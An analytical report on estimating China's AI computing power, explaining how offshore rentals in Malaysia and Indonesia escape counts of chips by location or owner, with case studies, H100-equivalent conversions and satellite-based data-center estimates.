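# Offshore data centers and rented cloud computing as gaps in estimates of a country's AI computing power

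## How a country's AI computing power is counted, and why firms rent abroad

Offshore compute is AI computing power that a country's firms use but that is located abroad. "Compute" means the capacity to train or run AI models, usually measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Chinese companies use offshore compute in Southeast Asia and, on a smaller scale, in Japan and elsewhere, mostly by renting it from foreign owners. Analysts miss this capacity when they estimate China's compute from the chips located in China or the chips that Chinese companies own. How much they miss depends on commercial contracts that outsiders rarely see.

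An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Training a model (adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of text or images) and running it afterwards both consist mostly of this arithmetic. The leading chips come from the American company Nvidia. Engineers mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, link the servers into a cluster over a fast network, and put the cluster in a data center, a building with a large power supply and cooling. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026 (*The Compute Coalition*, 2026).

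A firm can rent a cluster of chips from a cloud company instead of buying one, and use it over the internet from anywhere in the world, an arrangement known as remote access. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that a few uses, such as autonomous weapons, still require the chip itself to be at hand, but considers rented compute more than sufficient for training the most advanced models.

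### Why governments want a number

The U.S. government has the most immediate use for an estimate of a country's AI computing power. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and whether the restrictions work depends on how much compute China has obtained despite them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate, includes the complaint that without a credible figure, judgments about the controls and the American lead are based on hunches.

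Accurate counts of computing power would matter more under an agreement on AI. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, or to pause them, each would want to know how many chips the other could use, because an undeclared cluster would be the obvious place to break the agreement. Even without an agreement, governments need accurate counts for planning, because a rival with twice the computing power their analysts assumed can train a stronger model, or the same model sooner, with little warning.

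The accuracy needed depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate that is right within a factor of two may be enough to tell whether export controls are having an effect, but it is nearly useless for checking compliance with a cap, because a violation could fall entirely within the margin of error.

### Chips, H100-equivalents and training runs

Chips differ so much in power that a simple count is misleading, so analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (operations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count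 as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure instead.

Peak arithmetic is a crude measure, because a chip's speed in practice also depends on its memory and software. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. By peak arithmetic, these equal only some 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 0.15 each. Yet the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference (running a finished model to answer users). A country's H100e total is therefore a better guide to how much training it can do than to how many users it can serve.

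US export rules use their own measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers involved. The rate is doubled because each step is a multiplication plus an addition. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 times 16, or a little over 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives 15,832 for the H100 and its successor the H200, 36,000 for the newer B200 and 54,000 for the B300. Dividing by the H100's figure makes a B200 worth about 2.3 H100e and a B300 about 3.4. ChinaTalk uses roughly 2.5 for the B200, so two careful conversions of the same chip can differ by a tenth.

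Going from chips to a training run takes two more quantities, efficiency and time:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak performance that the run achieves. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At an assumed 35 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform 10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10^25, operations. At the same utilization, 5,000 chips would take 180 days to perform as many operations.

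Outsiders can sometimes learn the first two factors, the number of chips and their speed, from shipping records and specification sheets. Only the firm that runs the job, and perhaps the company that rents it the chips, knows the other two. Renting makes the time factor harder to estimate. A firm that rents 10,000 chips for three months gets 2,500 chip-years of computing, but an analyst who counts its chips on a single day will credit it with either 10,000 or none, depending on whether that day falls within the rental period.

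### Three ways to assign a chip to a country

Suppose a firm from country A rents 10,000 H100s that belong to a firm from country B and sit in a data center in country C. How much compute does A have?

Analysts can count an AI chip toward the country where it sits (a location count), the home country of the company that owns it (an owner count), or the home country of the company that uses it (a user count).

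| | Country A, the user's home | Country B, the owner's home | Country C, the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location count | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Owner count | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| User count | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is correct and adds up to 10,000 chips. Combining A's figure from the bottom row with B's from the middle row counts the same 10,000 chips twice, giving a false total of 20,000.

The top row is the result for a territorial monitor, meaning an agency or analyst that tracks what is physically in a country. Such a monitor finds nothing in A but may find a good deal in C, because satellite images and grid records can reveal a large data center, though they don't identify its tenant.

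Which row to use depends on the question. The user count is most relevant to who could train a powerful model next year. Inspectors need the location count because they can only visit physical sites. The owner count bears on who could cut the user off. B's firm can decline to renew the lease, and C's government can close the site, so 10,000 rented chips are less secure for A than 10,000 at home, even though the H100e figure is the same.

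Epoch AI explicitly counts chips by owner, so when an AI lab uses a cloud company's chips, it credits them to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own only a small part of the compute they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. This doesn't affect the American total, because the labs and the cloud companies are both American. But when a company rents chips from a foreign owner, the chips count toward the owner's country instead of the renter's. Epoch AI's Chinese category covers chips that it infers were sold to companies based in China. It excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also obtain cloud compute offshore. Ownership itself can be unclear, since developers and outside investors sometimes own a data center jointly with the technology company that uses it.

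Nobody has published a good user count, because cloud companies hold the information and have little reason to share it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would say. Its own estimate adds a location count of the chips inside China to a user count of the chips that Chinese firms use remotely. Remote access supplies about 1,026,000 of the roughly 2.8 million H100e in that estimate, or over a third. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is nearer a quarter, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

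### Why Chinese firms rent

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and comparable chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the restricted models in arithmetic but had slower links between chips, and a year later the United States restricted those too. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the 2023 rules also required a license for a controlled chip anywhere in the world if it was for a company with its headquarters in China, or for one whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) had its headquarters there. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary, for example, could no longer buy the chips without one.

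A firm that US export controls barred from buying advanced AI chips could still rent them from a foreign owner. Until November 2026, companies and analysts generally treated such rentals as lawful, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, had itself advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS restricted such rentals that month and now says its 2023 rule already covered some of them.

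For a while, Nvidia's H20 chip gave Chinese firms a reason to train their models in China, but in April 2025 the Trump administration moved to restrict that chip as well. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that offshore training then increased steadily, and they put Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asia (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, The Irish Times, 2025). The sources are anonymous and give no chip numbers, so the story is evidence that offshore training increased but gives little indication of how much. DeepSeek was an exception, according to the story. It had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the bans and was training in China.

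Two other details in that story complicate a count based on who uses the computing power. Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to do any training on a domestic client's own data within China. They also use some of the capacity they lease in Southeast Asia to serve cloud customers abroad, so counting all of it toward the development of Chinese models would overstate how much computing power goes to that work.

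Chinese firms could also have rented inside the United States, where BIS had even less power to stop them. Tan suspects that they prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders, but notes that information on Chinese rentals in the United States is limited.

Beijing has also made it harder for Chinese firms to buy advanced chips. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Chinese government told companies to suspend orders while it decided whether to allow the purchases, according to a report that RTÉ carried. The first deliveries followed that summer, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, which he understood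 to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. A count of chips on the mainland would miss those held abroad, even though Chinese firms own and use them.

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, two people told Reuters in a report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received around 10,000, but Beijing had still not approved imports in volume because it was reluctant to rely more on American technology. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100e. It is unclear whether a count by location should include these chips in China's total, since they are on Chinese territory but outside the mainland, and are unused in storage.

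Domestic production does not fill the gap. Chinese output doubled in 2026 but would reach only 3.5 million chips, against demand far above 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, which relays the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, published the following month, reports that about 1 million of those 3.5 million chips are made overseas. It lists the main suppliers as Huawei with 1.6 million chips, Alibaba and Baidu with about 1 million, and Cambricon with 300,000.

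Most of the 2.9 million chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu are weak. ChinaTalk rates Huawei's 910C at about 0.77 H100e (the equivalent of 0.77 Nvidia H100 chips), Cambricon's chips at about 0.26, and Alibaba's and Baidu's at 0.15 or less. At those rates, the 2.9 million chips equal a little under 1.5 million H100e, even if every Huawei chip is a 910C. Newer designs may be more powerful than these rates suggest. Still, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

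Chinese firms have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards, which export rules permit, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of the newer RTX Pro 5500. One source in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* said that buyers might receive 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. The companies want these cards mainly for inference. The remaining legal way to train on Nvidia's best hardware, such as the B300, which American rules bar from sale to China, was to lease it abroad.

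Renting abroad was getting harder for Chinese firms even before BIS acted. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners verbally that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. The instruction does not apply to existing leases, and Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

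## Engineers who carried training data to Malaysia in 2025

The most detailed public account of one of these rentals is *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025). According to the report, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer, which its sources did not name, flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data to train a model there, and later flew home with the results.

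Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a far larger figure, 4.8 petabytes, because it counts 80 terabytes for each drive. Huang and Lin report a total of 80 terabytes across all 60 drives, or about 1.3 terabytes each, which is an ordinary size.

### The steps of the run and the traces they left

The work started in China, where engineers spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data sets and adjusting the training program. They expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. Outsiders could not have told at this stage that the training would happen abroad, since a firm preparing to train at home would do the same work on the same machines.

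The engineers flew the 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia because they judged that sending it over the internet could take months. The transfer would take 74 days at a steady 100 megabits per second, or about a week at ten times that speed. For an earlier job in 2024 they had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they split them among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. A customs officer who opened a suitcase would have found ordinary computer storage. Airline and immigration records would show four travelers, but not what they had come to do.

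The developer also needed a local company to sign for the servers. In July 2024 it had used the same data center through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as parent. Huang and Lin found this in a corporate registry document. The registration is the best paper trace in the case, but it is hard to use without a tip, because a registry search for Chinese owners would have ended at the offshore holding company.

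Chinese firms may have used local subsidiaries for purchases as well as leases. Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, reported US guidance that suggested the best American chips had been reaching subsidiaries of Chinese AI firms in places like Malaysia. Chips bought that way belong to a Chinese group, so a count by owner should include them in China's total if the analyst can trace the subsidiary to its parent.

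The lease is a private contract. The data center's operator knew who the real customer was, since it had proposed the change of entity. Nvidia and the server vendors could have found out through an audit, though several intermediaries usually stand between them and the user. The Malaysian government had no routine way to find out. Its trade ministry said that servers with AI chips are not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (The Star, *Miti probes alleged breach involving Nvidia-powered AI chips*, 2025). The ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It also said that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that no one may circumvent export controls (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025).

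Leases can also change hands without the hardware moving. Earlier in 2025, a Beijing-based firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had earmarked for an American cloud company. At eight chips per server, 1,600 chips passed from an American user to a Chinese one, with no change in counts of chips by location or by owner.

The owner of a server can also be in a different country from its users. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, told Huang and Lin that he had put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease out. The fund's manager first secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. Counting servers by owner would credit them to the fund's home country.

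The run's electricity use would have been hard to notice from outside the data center. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 300 of them need about 3 megawatts, plus some for cooling. The real-estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle put data-center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at nearly 2,000 megawatts, so the run would have used less than a fifth of one percent of it. Satellite images would not reveal the run, and a grid operator would see normal data-center power use. The site's operator could see that the servers were busy. Trade statistics record bulk shipments of chips but not who rents them. Taiwan's figures show Malaysia importing $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024.

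The engineers brought back only several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called its weights). If each parameter takes two bytes, 300 gigabytes would hold at most 150 billion of them. Sending 300 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes under seven hours, while sending the training data at that speed would have taken months. A developer could therefore fly the data out and send the model home over the internet, leaving border officials nothing to inspect on the return trip.

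Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, described the same sequence to Asia Times: "you can export your data to train your model. Then you import it back." Only the finished model enters China, as a file, so authorities watching for smuggled servers have none to find.

### How large the run could have been

Huang and Lin do not give the type of chip, the number of chips in each server or the length of the run. An estimate therefore needs assumptions. Eight H100s to a server makes 2,400 chips. At 40 percent utilization for 30 days, the formula for total operations gives

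2,400 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

The engineers left in early March and were back before the article appeared in mid-June, so the run can hardly have lasted much more than 90 days. The type of chip is less certain. "Advanced Nvidia chips" could mean the older A100, which does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or the newer B200, which does about 2,250 trillion, although few B200s had shipped by that March.

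| 2,400 chips at 40% utilization | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| H100 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| B200 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though the number of servers is the same throughout. Lower utilization, or a run on only some of the servers, would make the low end even lower.

Developers of the leading American models of 2025 and 2026 have mostly not disclosed their training compute, so the useful comparisons are with slightly older models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic, for the final training run of V3, the model underlying the R1 chatbot it released in January 2025. The Malaysian cluster would supply 1.7 million chip-hours in 30 days and reach DeepSeek's figure in 48. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024,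 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, some 15 times the 30-day H100 estimate. Three hundred rented servers were thus enough to train a serious model, especially for a developer as efficient as DeepSeek, but the largest American companies were already using much more computing power.

A single job of this size hardly affects a national total. If the chips were H100s, they equal less than 0.25% of the roughly 1,026,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access. Five hundred such jobs that spring would affect the total far more than ten, but the evidence described above is too limited to show how many there were.

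### Whether distance rules out large runs

ChinaTalk confuses two kinds of delay when it says that network delay probably prevents Chinese firms from using remotely accessed computing capacity for large-scale training. If it were right, more than a third of its estimate of China's compute would be of little use for building new models.

In a large training run, each chip works on its share of the data or the model, then exchanges results with the other chips before the next step begins. Chips sit idle while they wait for these results. Signals cross a single data center in microseconds, but light in an optical fiber needs over 20 milliseconds to travel the distance between Beijing and Kuala Lumpur, about 4,300 kilometers. The volume of data is a bigger problem. If a run for a model with 150 billion parameters were split between the two cities, each full exchange could mean sending 300 gigabytes,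 which takes four minutes on a link of 10 gigabits per second, and a run needs many thousands of exchanges.

None of that traffic crosses a border when one cluster handles the whole run. The training data and the finished weights each cross once. An engineer in Beijing who checks on the job or restarts it waits a fraction of a second for a reply, which makes no difference to a run lasting weeks. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article made much the same objection and thought restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad were probably the bigger barrier.

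According to NDTV's account of a Wall Street Journal report, entrepreneur Derek Aw's company put more than 300 servers with H100s into a data center in Brisbane in June 2024, and three weeks later they were processing AI algorithms for a company in Beijing. That work may not have been training. But anonymous sources told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asia.

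Distance limits what a firm can do with chips spread across many sites. Ten clusters of 2,400 chips in different countries do not readily combine into one cluster of 24,000, so total offshore compute is a poor guide to the largest single training run. To estimate that, an analyst needs the size of the biggest cluster that one firm can rent.

### What has to stay in China

The ban on moving private data out of the country, which industry insiders described to the Financial Times, is a firmer constraint than delay. It restricts which data can leave China but not how large a training run can be. A firm can train a general model abroad on data it is free to export, bring the weights back, and then adapt the model to a Chinese bank's or hospital's records on chips in China. The first stage usually needs far more compute than the second, so the firm can do most of the computing abroad and still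 comply. Huang and Lin do not say where the spreadsheets, images and video clips in the suitcases came from, so their account is not evidence that the developer broke the ban.

An H100 in Johor and an H100 in Shanghai count the same in an estimate measured in H100e, but only the one in Shanghai can lawfully be used to process a Chinese client's private data.

Counts of chips by location or owner leave out capacity leased abroad, so they are much more accurate for DeepSeek, which was an exception because it trained its models in China. According to The Irish Times, Huawei had also stationed engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters to work on the next generation of Chinese chips. An analyst who treated DeepSeek as typical of Chinese developers would conclude that chips inside China account for most of the country's training. If the sources are right, that conclusion would be badly wrong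 for Alibaba and ByteDance.

### INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta

A second small case, unlike the Malaysian one, has a reported chip count. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rents capacity on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 chips, or 2,304 chips, for about $100 million and had installed them at its site in Jakarta by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. The racks hold about 5,800 H100e by ChinaTalk's factor of 2.5, or about 5,200 by the ratio of TPP figures. Either way, the cluster has over twice the compute of the one in Malaysia, if that one used H100s.

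Accounts of the same investigation disagree about where the servers went. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation*, they were delivered to "Chinese shores". The Journal's own subheading, which The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025) reproduces, places them in Indonesia. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, also said that INF never gets physical access to the chips, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, a brief summary on a hardware news site. Jakarta is therefore the better-supported location. An analyst who relied on both versions might count the same 2,304 chips twice, once as smuggled into China and again as rented abroad.

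Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres then found INF as a customer before Indosat committed to buying the racks, so Chinese demand helped bring the chips to Indonesia. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF's founder Qi Yuan heads the AI institute, took part in the negotiations, but INF signed the contract.

IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* identifies Aivres as the former Inspur Systems, an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a Chinese company in the Inspur group. In 2023 the United States put Inspur Group on its Entity List, which restricts sales to the companies on it, but Aivres itself is not listed. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with the export rules of the time. INF says it does no research with military applications.

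Trade records identify the exporter and the company that receives the servers. The New York Times and the data firm ImportGenius used them to trace at least $5.6 billion of exports from Aivres to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*. The Indosat order equals less than 2 percent of that total. INF does not appear in the chain of sales because it bought computing time.

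Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is Indonesian, but it was formed in a 2022 merger between Indosat Ooredoo and Hutchison Asia Telecom Group, and the Qatari group Ooredoo calls it an affiliate, according to Fortune's *Qatar Ooredoo Nvidia Nokia unveil multi billion dollar AI compute platform* (2026). A count by owner could therefore credit the chips to Indonesia or, if it traced ownership further up, to Qatar. A count by user would assign them to China, though possibly not all of them, because Sinha said the setup would also support AI tools for Indonesia and Southeast Asia. Neither company has published how the capacity is divided.

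## ByteDance in Malaysia: a visible data center with an invisible tenant

The Malaysian and Indonesian clusters described so far held a few thousand chips each, too few to stand out among ordinary data centers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents clusters too, and its largest reported one in Southeast Asia would hold around a hundred times as many chips as the one the four engineers flew to. A data center that size is clearly visible in satellite images. Analysts can estimate its power and, more roughly, its number of chips, but they can't tell from the images that ByteDance is the customer.

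### The Oracle cluster

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, is the larger of ByteDance's two reported suppliers in Malaysia. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describe ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. They credit the partnership with turning Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into the world's second-largest AI hub. In June 2025 they expected the companies' biggest shared cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and perhaps 2,000 megawatts by 2028.

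Those figures are for power. A B300 needs about 2.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 600 megawatts would run about 250,000 of them. At 3.4 H100e per chip, that is about 850,000 H100e, more than four-fifths of the total ChinaTalk counted as remote access.

The numbers for this cluster are more precise than the evidence supports. Ontiveros and colleagues present the cluster as a belief, and say only that it is "widely believed" that ByteDance gets most of Oracle's Southeast Asian capacity. They draw on a SemiAnalysis model of data centers, which the firm sells to companies and does not publish, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. So outsiders cannot check how SemiAnalysis matched a tenant to a site.

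At the time of the SemiAnalysis report, Oracle leased data-center halls from developers instead of building its own, filled them with its own servers and rented out the computing. One of its main landlords in Asia is DayOne, formerly the international arm of the Chinese data-center company GDS. ByteDance was DayOne's biggest customer by committed power, and Oracle was second. ByteDance may therefore use DayOne's buildings both as a direct tenant and as a user of Oracle's chips in halls that Oracle leases.

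DayOne filed for an American stock listing in October 2026, and its prospectus supports part of this account. According to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*, Malaysia accounted for 87 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and one unnamed customer with a leading short-form video platform accounted for 69.2 percent. A Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times as *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*, identifies the biggest customer as ByteDance.

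The 69.2 percent does not measure ByteDance's AI computing power. It would leave out halls that Oracle leases and fills with chips for ByteDance, which would count as Oracle's business, and it could include halls that ByteDance leases directly for ordinary TikTok servers. Under the 2023 US rule, ByteDance needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips for the halls it leases directly, so any such chips there probably belong to another company.

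Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists Oracle as one of five American companies that together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its American total therefore includes any Oracle chips that ByteDance uses in Johor, along with the chips that train OpenAI's models.

### The Aolani cluster

The other supplier is Aolani Cloud, a neocloud, or cloud company that mainly buys AI chips and rents them out. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 500 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks in Malaysia through Aolani. At 72 B200s per rack, that is about 36,000 chips, and the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Aivres, the server maker that also supplied the Jakarta cluster, was to provide the racks, and Aolani would own and operate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud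 operator*.

Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. When the Journal asked about the new cluster, Aolani said it follows all export rules and that its customers do not own its chips or have any claim on them. Nvidia said the rules allow companies to build and run clouds outside controlled countries. These statements confirm the type of arrangement, but the chip count and the price come from unnamed sources.

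The source of the money is also unclear. Aolani told the Journal that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so the planned cluster would have been worth about 25 times as much as that hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that initial payments had been made but does not identify the payer. If ByteDance prepaid for years of use, Aolani would still legally own the cluster, but ByteDance would carry much of the financial risk.

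| | Oracle cluster | Aolani cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Reported size | 600–700 MW, or roughly 250,000 B300s | about 36,000 B200s |
| Location count | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Owner count | United States | Singapore or the Cayman Islands |
| User count | China, in whole or part | China, in whole or part |
| Main evidence | SemiAnalysis's research | The Journal's unnamed sources |

Companies sometimes revise such plans before the chips arrive. In September 2026 Aolani announced a further deal with Nvidia for 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips (the B300 generation) in Malaysia and the Philippines, due in early 2027. According to Aolani (2026), the deal would bring its total to just over 48,000. Subtracting the new chips leaves about 26,000 for everything else the company has deployed, 10,000 fewer than the Journal reported for ByteDance alone. Perhaps the ByteDance order shrank, or part of it switched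 to the newer chip. Either way, an estimate that still counts 36,000 B200s conflicts with the company's later figures.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI publishes estimates of large data centers and the method behind them. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or a database, then look for it in overhead images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. For detail, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, which is sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.

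Analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by a combination of three features: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators (usually diesel), and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* treats the cooling as the hardest to hide, because billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without it.

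A building's area is a poor guide to its power, since one hall can hold several times the load of another the same size, but it is more useful for catching mistakes. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

After identifying the cooling units, the researchers estimate how much heat each can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up. They fitted this relationship to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate

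IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The overhead is there because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. To get the power of the whole site, they multiply IT power by a factor called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), by default 1.2 for giants such as Google and 1.4 for other operators. To turn IT power into chips, they calculate

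number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover processors, memory, networking and storage. For Nvidia's NVL72 racks, their product is about 1.74. The last step converts chips into H100e.

### How well the estimates match disclosed figures

The cooling step has done well where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document listed a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI calls its estimates near-perfect in the two cases where it had the true cooling capacity. Where it could compare only with another figure, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure.

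Those results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. Based on product specifications alone, errors could be as large as a factor of two. More generally, Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The method does not work at all on some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

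Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. For the data center that Oracle and OpenAI use in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Fewer documents such as permits may exist for a site abroad.

Images also show power equipment more reliably than they show what is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to judge when a data center has started up. Heat confirms that machines are working, but chips produce heat whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. Power readings taken every few seconds might help distinguish the two, because a large training run loads thousands of chips in step, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. However, only the utility and the site's operator would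 normally have these readings, which would not identify the customer.

### The campus at Nusajaya

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* applies the method to a DayOne campus in Johor. It estimates that the campus has 473 megawatts of IT power and 584,000 H100 equivalents as of October 2026, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

| Date | What Epoch AI relied on | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
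| December 2024 | DayOne's own report on buildings 1 and 2 | 50 MW | 34,000 H100e |
| January 2026 | Buildings 3 to 6 looked complete | 240 MW | 282,000 H100e |
| October 2026 | Expected completion of buildings 7 to 10 | 473 MW | 584,000 H100e |

The last row is a forecast. Epoch AI's latest image dates from March 27, 2026, when buildings 7 to 10 looked mostly complete. Epoch AI allowed three months for construction to finish and three more for the site to reach full power. The 233 megawatts it expected from these buildings, nearly half of the 473 total, therefore depend on an assumed schedule. DayOne's figures fit that schedule, though they cover all its sites. Its capacity in service rose from 675 megawatts in June to 962 on September 20, according to ServerNews' *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха* (2026), a Russian trade report on the prospectus. That increase of 287 megawatts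 is large enough to include the 233.

The compute figure is less certain than the power figure. It comes to 680 H100e per megawatt for the first two buildings, which is what H100s would give, and about 1,300 for the later ones, because Epoch AI assumes they hold B300s. If all ten buildings held H100s, the same 473 megawatts would support only about 320,000 H100e.

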